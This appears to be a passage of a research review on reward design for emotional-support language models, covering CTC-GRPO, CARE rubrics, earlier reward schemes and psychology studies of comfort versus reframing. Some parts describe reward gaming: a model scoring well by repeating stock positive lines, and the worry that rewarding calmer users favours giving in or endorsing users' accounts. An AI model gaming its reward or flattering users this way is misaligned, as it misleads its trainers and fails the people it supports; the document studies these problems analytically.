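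The simulator keeps two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship. Each scenario has a starting state, a realistic good ending and a clear failure, which correspond to final scores of 0, +100 and −100. In a good ending to a Defense scene, the user is calmer and still willing to talk, even if they don't like the answer.

The researchers' training method, Centered Turn-Credit GRPO (CTC-GRPO), starts from the usual GRPO advantage for the final score. It then adjusts each reply's credit using the changes right after that reply. The process reward at turn $t$ is

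$$r_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{fall in negative emotion}}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{rise in relationship}}{100}$$

and the reply's advantage is

$$A_t = A_{\text{final}} + 15\,(r_t - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the conversation's average process reward. Subtracting this average is the centring. The adjustments within a conversation add up to zero, so they move credit from its weaker replies to its stronger ones without changing the average. The factor of 15 is there because process rewards are tiny. A typical one differs from the average by a few hundredths, while the GRPO advantage is around 1.

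EIBench's simulator normally limits each change to 8 points, and to 10 in extreme cases, so the wedding example fits if all its changes are halved. Suppose both scores improve or worsen by the same amount at each turn. Conversation B has changes of −1, 3.5, 10 and 7.5, with an average of 5, and a GRPO advantage of +1. Its opening question gets

$$1 + 15 \times \frac{-1 - 5}{100} = 0.10$$

and its challenge gets 1.75. In conversation A, the sympathetic opening gets −0.25. The question therefore comes out ahead of the sympathy, but only because the changes are small. With the original changes, the question would get −0.80 and the sympathy +0.50. CTC-GRPO doesn't divide the process rewards by their standard deviation, so the balance between the immediate effect and the final result depends on how strongly the simulated user reacts. MICA would give the same credit in both cases.

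Without centring, every reply in B would get an extra 0.75 and every reply in A an extra 0.38. GRPO's advantages normally average zero over the group, so training reinforces some conversations and discourages others. The extra credit would push towards reinforcing both conversations just because both users ended up feeling better, and would partly cancel the worse one's penalty.

### What each part of CTC-GRPO contributed

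CTC-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score from −22.4 to +22.4. The researchers also trained versions with one component missing:

| Qwen3-8B | Support | Repair | Charm | Defense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −43.3 | −35.9 | +14.6 | −21.4 | −22.4 |
| No process reward | −6.2 | −14.1 | +22.6 | −16.0 | −4.9 |
| No centring | +23.6 | +7.8 | +14.2 | −2.0 | +10.0 |
| No minimum spread | +30.2 | +10.1 | +37.2 | −11.1 | +14.4 |
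| Full CTC-GRPO | +43.5 | +15.6 | +37.8 | +0.2 | +22.4 |

The version without a process reward is essentially plain GRPO on the final score. It scored 17.5 points higher than the untrained model but stopped improving after about 80 training steps. Adding the centred process reward raised the score by another 27.3 points. This is the most direct evidence that turn-level information helps a model trained on the final score, because the final reward stays the same and only the division of credit changes. The researchers report one score per version, but the gap is large and appears in all four types of scene.

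Centring accounts for 12.4 points of the average. The uncentred version improved at first, then began to decline shortly after its average reward became positive. This fits the explanation above, because most conversations would start to receive extra credit at that point.

GRPO turns even tiny differences between final scores into full-sized advantages. CTC-GRPO sets a minimum spread by never dividing by a standard deviation smaller than 0.1 on its −1 to +1 scale, so groups of nearly tied conversations cause smaller updates.

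The model also improved when tested with other simulators. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro playing the user, the trained 8B model scored +16.6, up from −23.7. On SAGE, the support benchmark whose simulator RLVER trained on, its score rose from 16.3 to 28.7. The drop from +22.4 with the training simulator to +16.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests that the model learned some of the training simulator's preferences along with more general skills.

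CTC-GRPO combines the final score with immediate changes. The researchers didn't test immediate changes alone or give a reply extra credit for the turns that follow it, so these experiments don't show what that extra credit would add. This matters because the simulator's instructions normally require several good replies before a large improvement, and the reply that triggers the improvement gets the process credit for it. The earlier replies that made it possible then fall below the conversation's average and lose credit, apart from their share of the final result.

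### Holding a limit under pressure

On EIBench's original leaderboard, 14 of the 15 models scored lowest in Defense scenes. The exception, the untrained Qwen3-8B, did even worse in Support and Repair. In Defense scenes, all 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, left the user in a worse state on average than at the start. Most did well in Support and Charm, where being warm and attentive is often enough.

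In one Defense test, a customer asks for a full refund 35 days after a purchase, although the policy allows only 14. The untrained Qwen3-8B repeats the policy in almost the same words. Negative emotion ends at 91 and the relationship at 8, for a score of −81. The CTC-GRPO model first says that this must be frustrating and asks what stopped working. The product turns out to lack a feature the customer needs, and the model offers to report the problem and credit the account for the wasted time. Negative emotion ends at 52 and the relationship at 58, for a score of +38.

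The questions matter here because they lead to something the model can offer without breaking the policy. But across all 64 Defense tests, the trained model averaged only +0.2, leaving users about where they started on average, compared with −16.0 for plain GRPO.

The Defense score depends only on the user's emotion and the relationship, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model kept its limit. The simulator also receives the user's profile but not the model's. In another example, Lin has fallen out with Sam and wants a friend, Wei, to drop Sam from a weekend plan. The model plays Wei, with instructions to make Lin feel heard without taking sides. If it agreed to exclude Sam, Lin would get what she wanted, and the simulator could reasonably report that she was calmer and felt closer to Wei.

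Lin's profile also includes an instruction not to soften during the first three or four turns, whatever Wei says. Conversations last at most eight turns, so for up to half of this conversation, the immediate changes can show which replies made things worse but not which ones helped.

The refund example suggests that the trained model learned to hold its limit more kindly. But the researchers don't report how often it held the limit and how often it gave in. A process reward that credits every drop in anger would encourage both, and giving in may earn that reward faster.

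## Can rewards for single replies work without looking ahead?

A reward for a single reply can take account of later turns without simulating them if the scoring criteria reflect what tends to help later. An experienced supporter could rate the question that opened the second wedding conversation highly straight away, because questions like that often help later in the conversation. A trainer can try to build the same knowledge into the criteria. The most ambitious attempt, a method called CARE, gets very good results. But its criteria come from people's opinions of single replies, and its developers haven't checked those opinions against how the conversations turned out.

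GRPO makes it possible to state what the criteria have to achieve. Suppose all the replies in a group answer the same message, and each reply $a$ to the dialogue $s$ gets the score

$$S(s,a) = k(s)\,Q(s,a) + b(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return and $k(s)$ is positive. GRPO's normalisation removes both $b(s)$ and $k(s)$, so the advantages are the same as if the trainer knew the expected return of every reply. The scores can therefore be harsh at one stage of the conversation and generous at another without doing any damage. They only have to get the order of the replies right, and the relative gaps between them.

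### An early schedule for encouragement

In *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a model called Supporter on ESConv to empathise at first and then gradually encourage the person. A classifier $f$ scores how positive a message sounds, and two rewards use these scores.

The conversation-level reward compares the new reply $y$ with every message $c_t$ that the user has sent up to the current turn $T$:

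$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{10}\right)\big[f(y)-f(c_t)\big]$$

A more positive reply always gets a higher reward. The sum gains a term at each turn, so a positive tone adds about six times as much reward at turn 10 as at turn 1.

The turn-level reward is highest when the reply is as positive as the user's next message:

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{T}{10}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\,\big|f(y)-f(c_{\text{next}})\big|\right)$$

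This only resembles a one-turn look-ahead, because Supporter was trained on recorded conversations, without a simulated user. The next message in the recording is the person's answer to a human supporter, so it can't show how the person would have reacted to the model's reply.

Zhou and colleagues wanted the match with the next message to get closer towards the end. Their formula does the opposite, because its first factor falls to zero at turn 10. The two rewards together still produce roughly the intended schedule, once they have the weights that the researchers chose (0.1 for the conversation-level reward and 1 for the turn-level one):

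| Turn | Weight on sounding positive | Weight on matching the next message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0 |

Early on, when the person's messages are mostly gloomy, the model gets more reward for staying close to their mood, but later it gets more for being cheerful.

Removing both rewards lowered Supporter's conversation-level score from 0.743 to 0.664. The researchers didn't remove either one alone, so it is unclear which mattered. The model was also trained on the formula used to calculate this score, so some improvement was to be expected.

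A positivity score is also easy to game. MoEL, an older empathy model, came second with 0.658, ahead of two models built for emotional support. It often repeated stock lines such as "I am glad I could help you", which sound very positive whatever the person has said. Its score for coherence with the conversation was only 0.39, against 0.68 for Supporter.

Three crowdworkers who chatted with the models found Supporter more supportive than a standard ESConv model in 59 percent of comparisons and less supportive in 34 percent. They didn't try a version of Supporter without the emotion rewards.

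### Fixed criteria

More recent methods use a language-model judge with written criteria, which stock phrases are less likely to satisfy. In *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes an analysis of the person's feelings and then a reply. A judge scores how well the analysis understands the person, how well the reply expresses that understanding, and how the person would probably receive it. The reward is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 give 0.5, where an ordinary average would give 0.75.

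PERM also penalizes replies that ramble, repeat themselves or flatter. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, training with the full method raised the model's overall score from 60.1 to 66.6. Training without the penalty raised it only to 64.9, although the model's warmth score was higher, at 13.1 out of 20 compared with 12.7. The training used single exchanges, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation because people's needs often emerge over several turns.

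*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trains on points from the middle of longer conversations. The policy writes eight replies to the same dialogue. A third of the reward is for following the required format, a third for naming the right emotion, and a third for a judge's marks on relevance, fluency, empathy, persona consistency and safety. The model had already learned from example conversations, and reinforcement learning added little. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the empathy score from 3.74 to 3.79.

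Both methods score replies by the same criteria throughout a conversation. A reply that only asks a question is scored on empathy whether the person has just arrived in tears or has been calmly discussing their options for ten minutes.

### Criteria for each stage

Dividing the conversation into stages in advance is one way to make the criteria change. *StageWell* (2026) does this for a collection of Chinese support dialogues, in which every reply has to fit both the user's latest message and one of six stages. *DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) builds stages into the reward. It divides a first session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) into eleven stages, including a mood check, identifying problems, learning how thoughts affect feelings, and homework.

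At each turn, the policy picks one of seven intentions, such as offering support, clarifying something or identifying unhelpful thoughts, and a language model writes the reply. Half of the main reward depends on whether the reply follows from the client's message and meets the current stage's goal. The other half measures how much the client discloses, by counting first-person pronouns and mentions of topics like family and work. A small penalty discourages staying in a stage too long.

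Stage-based scores can reward a question even if it comforts nobody, because some stages are for finding things out. In tests, simulated clients opened up more to DeepSAGE than to systems without a learned policy. PPO normally also passes credit back from later turns, so these tests don't show whether stage-based scores are enough by themselves. Relief is measured as the client's starting distress minus the lowest level reached in the session, so a client who calms down briefly but leaves upset still counts as helped.

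A fixed sequence suits a therapy session with an agenda more than it suits someone who writes to a chatbot because a friend didn't invite them to a wedding.

### CARE writes a new rubric for every turn

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to decide what matters at each point. Their method is called Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution (CARE). Before each reply, a rubric generator reads the dialogue and divides a total weight of 1 between understanding the user, validating their feelings and strengthening their sense of agency. These correspond to the three needs in EMPA. Under each heading, it writes a few criteria for this particular turn and describes what would earn each mark from 0 to 5. A judge marks the reply on every criterion, and the reward is

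$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\bar{s}_d$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of heading $d$ and $\bar{s}_d$ is the reply's average mark under it.

Two of the published rubrics show how the weights can change which reply wins. Suppose the sympathetic opening in the wedding example gets 2 for understanding, 4 for validation and 2 for agency, and the question gets 4, 2 and 2:

| Published case | Understanding | Validation | Agency | Sympathy scores | Question scores |
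|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent blames themselves for a son's withdrawal | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| A couple may be breaking up | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

In practice the criteria would change too, and so would the marks. A high weight on validation also doesn't rule out disagreeing with the user. The reply to the self-blaming parent challenges their belief that they have failed and still gets full marks for validation.

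### Who decides what the user needs?

The generator, which is based on Qwen3-8B, learns in two steps:

1. It learns to write rubrics from 1,500 examples. These come from ESConv and another collection of support dialogues, MINT. A larger model writes each example rubric after seeing the dialogue, the supporter's actual reply and the strategies in that reply. Two other models check the result.
2. It learns from 2,800 human choices between two replies. The researchers took real users' conversations with chatbots, stopped them partway through, and had three strong models write the next reply. Three annotators judged each pair. The generator earns a reward when its rubric gives the preferred reply a higher score, and a smaller one when its weights match the strategies in that reply.

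The annotators were not the people who had asked for support, and they chose between replies without seeing what happened next. CARE can learn from their choices that a certain kind of question usually helps later, if the annotators know this. But if they simply prefer the kinder-sounding reply, CARE learns that preference too, and nothing later in the training corrects it.

On 166 unseen pairs, the generator's rubrics favoured the preferred reply 59.4 percent of the time and the other reply 29.1 percent, with the rest tied. After the first training step alone, the figures were 47.6 and 28.3 percent. The second step therefore turned many ties into correct choices but didn't reduce the wrong ones.

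### Does CARE give credit for later turns?

Huang and colleagues put CARE's reward into two existing training methods, RLVER and MICA, to make CARE(R) and CARE(M). They describe a process in which the policy writes six replies to the same message, the judge scores them all with the same rubric, and GRPO compares them. The reward formula contains only the marks for the reply itself, and no formula adds up the rewards from later turns. According to the appendix, the rubric score replaces the original reward instead of adding to it.

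CARE(R) credits each reply only for its own rubric score. It doesn't use the final emotion score, which Wang and colleagues used to reward the whole conversation.

CARE(M) is less clear, because Huang and colleagues also write that they leave the rollout and optimisation procedures of both methods unchanged. In MICA, half of a reply's credit comes from its discounted return, so an unchanged MICA would also credit a reply for later rubric scores. But MICA compares whole conversations that diverge after the first reply, which doesn't fit the description of six replies to one message. The formulas suggest that CARE(M) uses only a reply's own score, but they don't rule out that it kept MICA's return.

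### How well did it work?

All the trained models in this comparison started from Qwen2.5-7B. SentientBench is the same benchmark that RLVER used, and the scores are the simulated users' final emotion scores, with three different models in charge of the simulation:

| Model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.1 | 7.6 | 31.9 |
| PERM | 9.6 | 9.3 | 27.3 |
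| Kardia-R1 | 25.5 | 26.7 | 63.5 |
| RLVER | 46.5 | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| MICA (reproduced) | 79.0 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| CARE(M) | 87.4 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| CARE(R) | 91.4 | 98.9 | 96.5 |

CARE(R) reached much higher final emotion scores than RLVER, even though RLVER trained on the final score and CARE(R) apparently never used it. This is the best evidence so far that rewarding single replies can produce good results over a whole conversation, at least with simulated users.

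CARE(R)'s lead doesn't show that looking ahead is useless, because CARE(R) also had human preference data, a newer judge and six replies to every message, and any of these could explain part of the lead. Comparing CARE(R) with CARE(M) tests the effect of the horizon only if CARE(M) kept MICA's return. In that case, credit for later turns brought no visible benefit, since CARE(R) scored between 1 and 4 points higher with all three simulators.

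PERM's tiny gain suggests that good criteria for single exchanges don't necessarily work for longer conversations. PERM scored about the same as the untrained model with two of the simulators and lower with the third.

CARE also led on EMPA, but its lead over MICA ranged from 13 to 55 points depending on the judge. These scores use a different index from the one in MICA's own paper. On EQ-Bench 3, all three judges scored both versions of CARE higher than MICA overall but lower on warmth. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, CARE scored about 9.9 on warmth to MICA's 11.2, and about 12.7 on depth of insight to MICA's 11.5.

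### What did people prefer?

Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology compared replies from CARE(R), MICA and RLVER without knowing which system produced each one. Each annotator saw 30 dialogues from a pool of 50 and picked the best of three replies to the last message. Excluding ties, they chose CARE(R) 51.5 percent of the time, RLVER 24.6 percent and MICA 23.9 percent.

Chance would give a one-third share, so this is a clear preference. But it is a preference between single replies, which is what the rubric generator learned to predict. The 50 dialogues also came from the same collection as its training pairs. The result can't show whether people would feel better after a whole conversation with CARE.

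The annotators liked MICA's replies no more than RLVER's, although MICA scored 32 points higher on SentientBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Either MICA's advantage appears only over several turns, or the simulated users' scores reflect something that these annotators don't value.

### Validation first, understanding later

After the first training step, the generator gave understanding the highest average weight at every turn. The human choices changed this, giving validation the highest weight early in the conversation. Its lead then gradually shrank until understanding overtook it around turn 8. Agency's weight stayed well below both throughout.

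This might reflect what people need as a conversation goes on, or only their mood. The generator also gave validation more weight when the user expressed negative emotions, and users may be calmer by turn 8. Huang and colleagues show both patterns but don't separate them.

CARE's training conversations last exactly eight turns. If the turns are comparable, validation had the highest average weight for nearly all of the policy's training. CARE counts questions as a form of understanding, so an opening that only explores is at a disadvantage, although CARE(M) still asked more questions than MICA. ESConv's model of helping, by contrast, puts exploration before comforting. People who compare single replies may well prefer comfort at the beginning, but that preference doesn't show which opening leads to a better conversation.

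### Does the content of the reward matter more than its horizon?

Huang and colleagues also trained versions of CARE(R) with parts of the reward replaced, and tested them on SentientBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Reward | Score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| MICA's reward | 22.9 | 1.3% |
| Rubrics from before the preference training | 28.2 | 10.7% |
| Same six criteria at every turn, changing weights | 41.6 | 1.3% |
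| Changing criteria, equal weights | 64.2 | 34.3% |
| Full CARE | 91.4 | 72.3% |

Changing the criteria from turn to turn mattered more than changing the weights. But the rubrics from before the preference training changed both and still produced a worse model than the six fixed criteria did, so a changing rubric isn't automatically better. It is a little surprising that the preference training made such a difference when it only modestly improved the rubrics' agreement with people. No version had both fixed criteria and fixed weights, which would have been the most direct comparison with PERM and Kardia-R1.

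MICA's reward scored 22.9, far below the 79.0 that MICA itself scored. Leaving out credit for later turns probably doesn't explain such a large drop, because in MICA's own experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the immediate reward alone still produced most of the improvement. Much else changed too, including the groups of replies, the normalisation and the length of the training conversations.

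Ties may be part of the explanation. MICA's judge can give only a few scores for each need, and six replies to the same message could easily all get +1 on every need, which would teach the policy nothing. CARE's rubrics have seven or eight criteria on average, each with six possible marks, so they can separate replies that MICA's judge would score the same. Huang and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred.

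The comparison between 22.9 and 91.4 is more informative because the two training runs differ only in their reward. Both rewards have the same horizon, so the comparison suggests that what a reward measures can matter a great deal on its own, but it can't show what a longer horizon would add.

To find that out, a trainer could keep CARE's rubrics and its groups of six, and change only whether a reply also gets credit for the rubric scores that follow it. One of the six replies continues the conversation anyway, but the other five would each need a simulated continuation to turn 8. That comes to

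$$5 \times (7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 140$$

extra exchanges for every eight-turn conversation, which is a good reason to hope that the criteria can do the work instead.

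## In people, does relief now go with recovery later?

Immediate relief sometimes goes with later recovery. In the best-known experiment on this question, the listeners whose help lasted two days also helped most at once, because they got people to see an upsetting event differently. Comforting listeners made people feel closer to them but no less upset. So what comforts a person can differ from what helps later, but the difference may depend more on whether one measures closeness or distress than on when one measures it.

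### Relief and recovery

People talk about 80 to 95 percent of the emotional events they experience. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reviews studies of everyday life in which people who had talked about such events consistently said that it helped. Yet those events still upset them as much as events they had kept secret. These findings don't support most people's belief that talking gets the emotion out of their system.

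Rimé explains this by separating relief from recovery. Relief is feeling better because someone listened and cared, and he expects it to fade within hours. Recovery means that the event no longer upsets the person, which requires a change in their thinking. They may have to let go of a goal that the event blocked, repair a belief that it contradicted, or interpret the event differently. Otherwise, remembering the event brings the same emotion back.

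Comforting listeners, who offer empathy and validation, should therefore bring relief, and reframing listeners, who offer another way to see the event, should bring recovery. Comforting is what this report calls soothing, and reframing is a mild form of challenge. Exploration is not a separate category in the scheme, so most of the experiments below provide little evidence about the value of asking questions.

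### What happened two days later

Nils and Rimé showed 89 young people a film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a close friend, partner or sibling. The researchers had told this listener to be either empathic or emotionally neutral, and either to offer a positive perspective or to give no opinion. All the listeners asked the same questions.

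Right after the conversation, the participants rated how upset they were. Two days later, 81 of them came back, watched the film again and gave a new rating. They also rated how much the conversation had helped.

| Listener | Upset after talking (1–10) | Upset two days later (1–10) | Closeness after talking (1–7) | Perceived benefit (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and reframing | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
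| Empathy only | 7.6 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Reframing only | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Neither | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 3.7 |

Reframing made people 0.9 points less upset immediately and 1.4 points less upset two days later (about 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations). People with an empathic listener were at first 0.8 points more upset than people with a neutral one, but they also felt closer to the listener and less lonely. All three differences were gone two days later. People with an empathic listener still rated the conversation as slightly more helpful, though that difference could be due to chance.

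People who received both empathy and reframing did fairly well on every measure, and reframing did not measurably reduce closeness. This is some evidence against the idea that a supporter has to choose between being kind and being useful.

The experiment has limits. The reframing listeners could pass on good news, such as that the livestock markets had closed and that courts had tried some of the Nazis. A supporter rarely has facts like these about someone's divorce. Participants didn't rate how upset they were between the film and the conversation, and all of them talked, so the results can't show that talking to an empathic listener made anyone feel worse than before. The listeners were also people the participants already trusted.

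Some evidence supports this. Nils and Rimé describe an earlier experiment, also with a film, in which only people who talked to a challenging listener recovered better than people who didn't talk at all. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology has published a summary of newer research in which a friend's reframing helped both in the moment and over time.

### Does it work for people's own troubles?

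*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) tested written replies, which are closer to what a chatbot does. In the study, 115 people, mostly students, wrote for 15 minutes about a stressful event in their lives. About half wrote about their deepest emotions, and the others wrote about consequences, coping and what they could take from the event. Each person then got either no reply or a comforting or reframing one that supposedly came from another participant.

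Among people who had written about their emotions, negative emotions averaged 1.64 on a five-point scale after the reframing reply, 2.35 after the comforting reply and 2.19 after no reply. Batenburg and Das had expected comfort to work best for this group. The gap between the two replies is large, at nearly 0.9 standard deviations, but each group had only about 18 people. Neither reply made a difference to those who had already reframed the event in their own writing.

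Participants rated both replies as equally supportive, and their ratings were almost unrelated to how they felt (a correlation of 0.09). A reward based on how supportive a reply seems would have missed the difference between the two replies.

This can't all be put down to reframing, though. The reframing reply also included praise ("I admire the way you dealt with this situation"). The comforting reply was only a few sentences long, and part of it described the sender's own similar experience. Batenburg and Das used only one reply of each kind and didn't measure anyone's feelings later.

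### Weaker results in everyday life

Outside the laboratory, reframing seems to help much less. *May I Help You?* (Pauw, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered studies of people in romantic relationships. In one, 136 people answered questions six times a day for a week. When they said they had reframed their partner's situation or encouraged acceptance, the partner felt no better or worse. The partner felt worse when they had given advice, but better and closer to them when they had offered a distraction. In the other study, 361 people kept a diary for 12 days, and only being ignored by their partner went with feeling worse.

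*More Validation, Less Reappraisal* covers 131 people in Germany and 219 in the United States, who reported on more than 6,000 everyday interactions. They rated validation and soothing as the most effective of 15 ways to influence someone else's emotions, while reframing and problem-solving had inconsistent results.

These studies count against a simple rule that reframing works better, but they are weak evidence about recovery. People may give advice mainly when their partner is having a bad day, which would make advice look harmful. In *More Validation, Less Reappraisal*, the helper did the rating, and could see a friend calm down but not how the friend felt two days later.

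The strength of the emotion may explain some of the disagreement. In two studies of written support, including one on an online forum, *Effectiveness of extrinsic emotion regulation strategies in text-based online communication* found that both empathic replies and reframing eased negative emotions. Reframing and problem-solving helped with milder emotions but made no difference to intense ones. People may find it easier to rethink a film or a remembered stress than a death in the family the night before.

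### What do people want from a listener?

People mostly want comfort, or at least don't want reframing without it. In *Sense or sensibility?* (2017), 276 people imagined an upsetting situation and rated four replies from a friend. One reply offered only comfort, one offered only reframing, and two offered both in different orders. People liked pure reframing least, by 0.33 to 0.54 standard deviations. A second study with 187 people and new situations found gaps of 0.31 to 0.38 standard deviations.

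The dislike of reframing was strongest for anger and sadness. For regret, people liked pure reframing about as much as pure comfort, and for worry, in the second study, they preferred replies that included reframing to replies that only comforted. The researchers suggest that an angry or grieving person is certain about what happened, while a worried person still has something to find out. Someone left off a friend's wedding guest list is probably also certain about what happened.

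Some of the reframing was also tactless. The reply to a friend's suicide, for example, was that she had wanted this and no longer had to suffer. It is hard to know how much people disliked reframing itself and how much they disliked remarks like this.

Pauw et al. (2025), in *The Dynamics of Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, recorded eight-minute conversations among 208 people, half of whom told the other half about something upsetting. Speakers and listeners then watched the recordings and rated them in 20-second segments. Listeners tended to give more of the kind of support that speakers wanted. Stronger emotion made speakers want more of both kinds of support, including reframing, which the researchers had expected them to want less of. So even very upset people may be open to another perspective.

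### When the short term and the long term part

Expressive writing, in which people write about their deepest thoughts and feelings about a stressful event, is the clearest case of feeling worse first and better later. Batenburg and Das cite evidence that it raises distress and heart rate at the time but improves wellbeing in the longer run. They also describe a trial by Lu and Stanton in which writing that combined emotion with reframing improved both physical symptoms and positive mood the most.

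This resembles the invented conversation in which a question lowers the user's mood before it helps. But the writers are alone, so their temporary distress isn't a response to a supporter. The distress also may not cause the benefit. In Batenburg and Das's own experiment, people who reframed the event while writing felt better immediately afterward than those who wrote about their emotions.

Co-rumination means repeatedly going over the same problems with a friend and dwelling on the bad feelings. It has the opposite time course, since each conversation can feel supportive while the trouble builds up over weeks. It tends to go with closer friendships but also with depression. However, in *Helping to Feel Better or Do Better?*, people whose partners co-ruminated more also saw them as more helpful in reaching their goals, although this doesn't show whether they reached them.

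Reassurance seeking in anxiety is perhaps the most relevant case for an always-available chatbot. In the usual clinical account, someone who fears that a headache is a tumour asks whether it could be serious, hears that it is probably nothing, and feels better. The doubt returns, so they ask again. The relief rewards asking, and they never learn that they can live with the uncertainty. This is a clinical explanation of a pattern, not a measured effect of any particular reply. One reassuring answer is often what a worried person needs.

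Rewarding the whole conversation instead of each turn wouldn't detect co-rumination or repeated reassurance. The person leaves each conversation feeling better, so the reward would be high either way. The warning sign is that the person comes back with the same question.

### The case for comforting first

Nils and Rimé suggest that comfort may be the best response soon after an event, when people are least willing to change their view, and that reframing may work better later. Batenburg and Das describe a similar proposal by Jacobsen from 1986, in which people need emotional support in a crisis, help with rethinking during a period of change, and practical help when they face constant demands.

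In Clara Hill's model, which ESConv adapted, the helper also explores first, by listening, asking and reflecting feelings, before challenging anything. This order makes sense because a helper who challenges a belief in the first minute may not know enough to be right, and the person may stop talking. A badly timed challenge can also easily come across as invalidation. Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *The who and what of validation*, summarise earlier work linking invalidation to rising negative emotion and validation to falling negative emotion.

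There is little direct evidence for comforting people before reframing their situation. In the first study of *Sense or sensibility?*, people preferred that order to the reverse, but only by 0.23 standard deviations. The preference came mainly from a story about a generally bad day, and it didn't appear in the second study, which left that story out. In both studies, people reported what they would like, not what had helped them.

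Rimé's sequence also takes days and several conversations. A trainer who turns it into "validate for three turns, then reframe" is assuming that a few minutes of chat can have the same effect. That might be true for a minor upset, but I know of no reason to expect it after a bereavement.

### Soothing without agreeing

Comforting someone can include agreeing with their version of events, and the two are easy to confuse. Telling the person who wasn't invited to the wedding "It makes sense that you're hurt" soothes them, while "She clearly never cared about you" also endorses a guess about someone else's motives. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured comfort and agreement separately in GPT-5.6 Luna's replies to 2,991 Reddit posts, half from people venting and half from people seeking advice.

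The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored 8,930 of the replies for nine behaviours, which a statistical analysis sorted into three groups. Soothe covers comfort, calming and affirming the person's worth. Reframe covers alternative interpretations, psychological explanations and gentle moral pushback. Endorse covers agreement about causes, motives and blame, and language that heightens the emotion.

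| | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe, change from default (standard deviations) | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe, change from default | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse, change from default | +0.21 | −0.10 |
| Helpfulness rating (0–4; default 2.73) | 2.87 | 2.78 |

Soothing was almost uncorrelated with endorsement (0.04) and moderately correlated with reframing (0.31). A reward for soothing therefore doesn't have to reward agreement, at least in the replies this model already writes.

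The helpfulness ratings come from 94 American adults who each read one post and its three replies. They rated the friend and the therapist about equally, although the friend endorsed more and reframed less. When Chi and colleagues asked them to look for specific behaviours, they identified, by majority vote, 60 percent of the endorsements that both clinically trained annotators had marked.

That figure comes from 18 of 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. The same readers found only 67 percent of the reframing, so endorsement may not be much harder to notice than reframing. Even the trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), compared with 0.80 for soothing.

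The readers were also judging replies to strangers. Chi and colleagues don't measure whether endorsement made anyone feel worse later, and they point out that it can be right to agree with someone others have treated unfairly. Their results suggest that helpfulness ratings won't reliably penalise unfounded agreement, but whether such ratings encourage it is a separate question.

### What can a reward designer take from this?

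Recovery happens over days, but the schemes described so far all stop at the end of one conversation. Moving from an immediate reward to a ten-turn return extends the horizon by only a few minutes. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, even the first rating came after the whole conversation, so it corresponds to an end-of-dialogue reward.

That reward would have done well if it had measured how upset people were, because the four kinds of listener rank in the same order right after the conversation and two days later. A reward for closeness would have ranked the purely empathic listener first, even though that listener's friends were the most upset both times. RLVER's emotion score mixes mood with engagement in the conversation, so it could reward either. One experiment with about 20 people per group can't settle how to build a reward, but it is a good reason to score distress about the problem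 separately from warmth towards the supporter.

A trainer could also copy the second viewing of the film. After the conversation ends, the simulator could present the user with the problem again, for instance by showing wedding photographs to the user who wasn't invited, and score the reaction then. This would come closer to measuring recovery, if the simulator can distinguish being less troubled by the event from being pleased with the supporter.

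A dip in mood during a conversation is poor evidence of whether the person will recover later. Distress can come before improvement, as it does in expressive writing, but the people who were most upset after talking to a purely empathic friend had gained nothing from it two days later. None of these experiments compared mood changes after each reply with later recovery. Designers therefore have little basis for rewarding dips, or for penalising every small one. What the supporter does next probably matters more, though a real person, unlike most simulated users, may close the app before then.

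## Does rewarding immediate relief favour soothing over exploration or challenge?

Rewarding immediate relief might favour soothing, but the evidence is thin. No study of emotional-support training seems to have changed only the reward's time horizon and then counted how often the model soothed, asked questions or challenged the user. When MICA gave later effects more weight, conversations got longer, but it didn't count the types of reply. CARE did count them, and found more reframing after switching to a reward that scores one reply at a time. So a short horizon doesn't have to produce a model that only soothes.

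### What would count as a test?

To test this hypothesis, one could train two copies of the same model with the same simulated user, judge and training algorithm. The first copy would be trained on the change in the user's mood right after each reply, and the second on the undiscounted return. If the hypothesis is right, the first copy will give more replies that only soothe, and fewer that ask a question or challenge the user's view. If the two copies give about the same mix, or the second soothes more, the hypothesis is wrong for that simulator.

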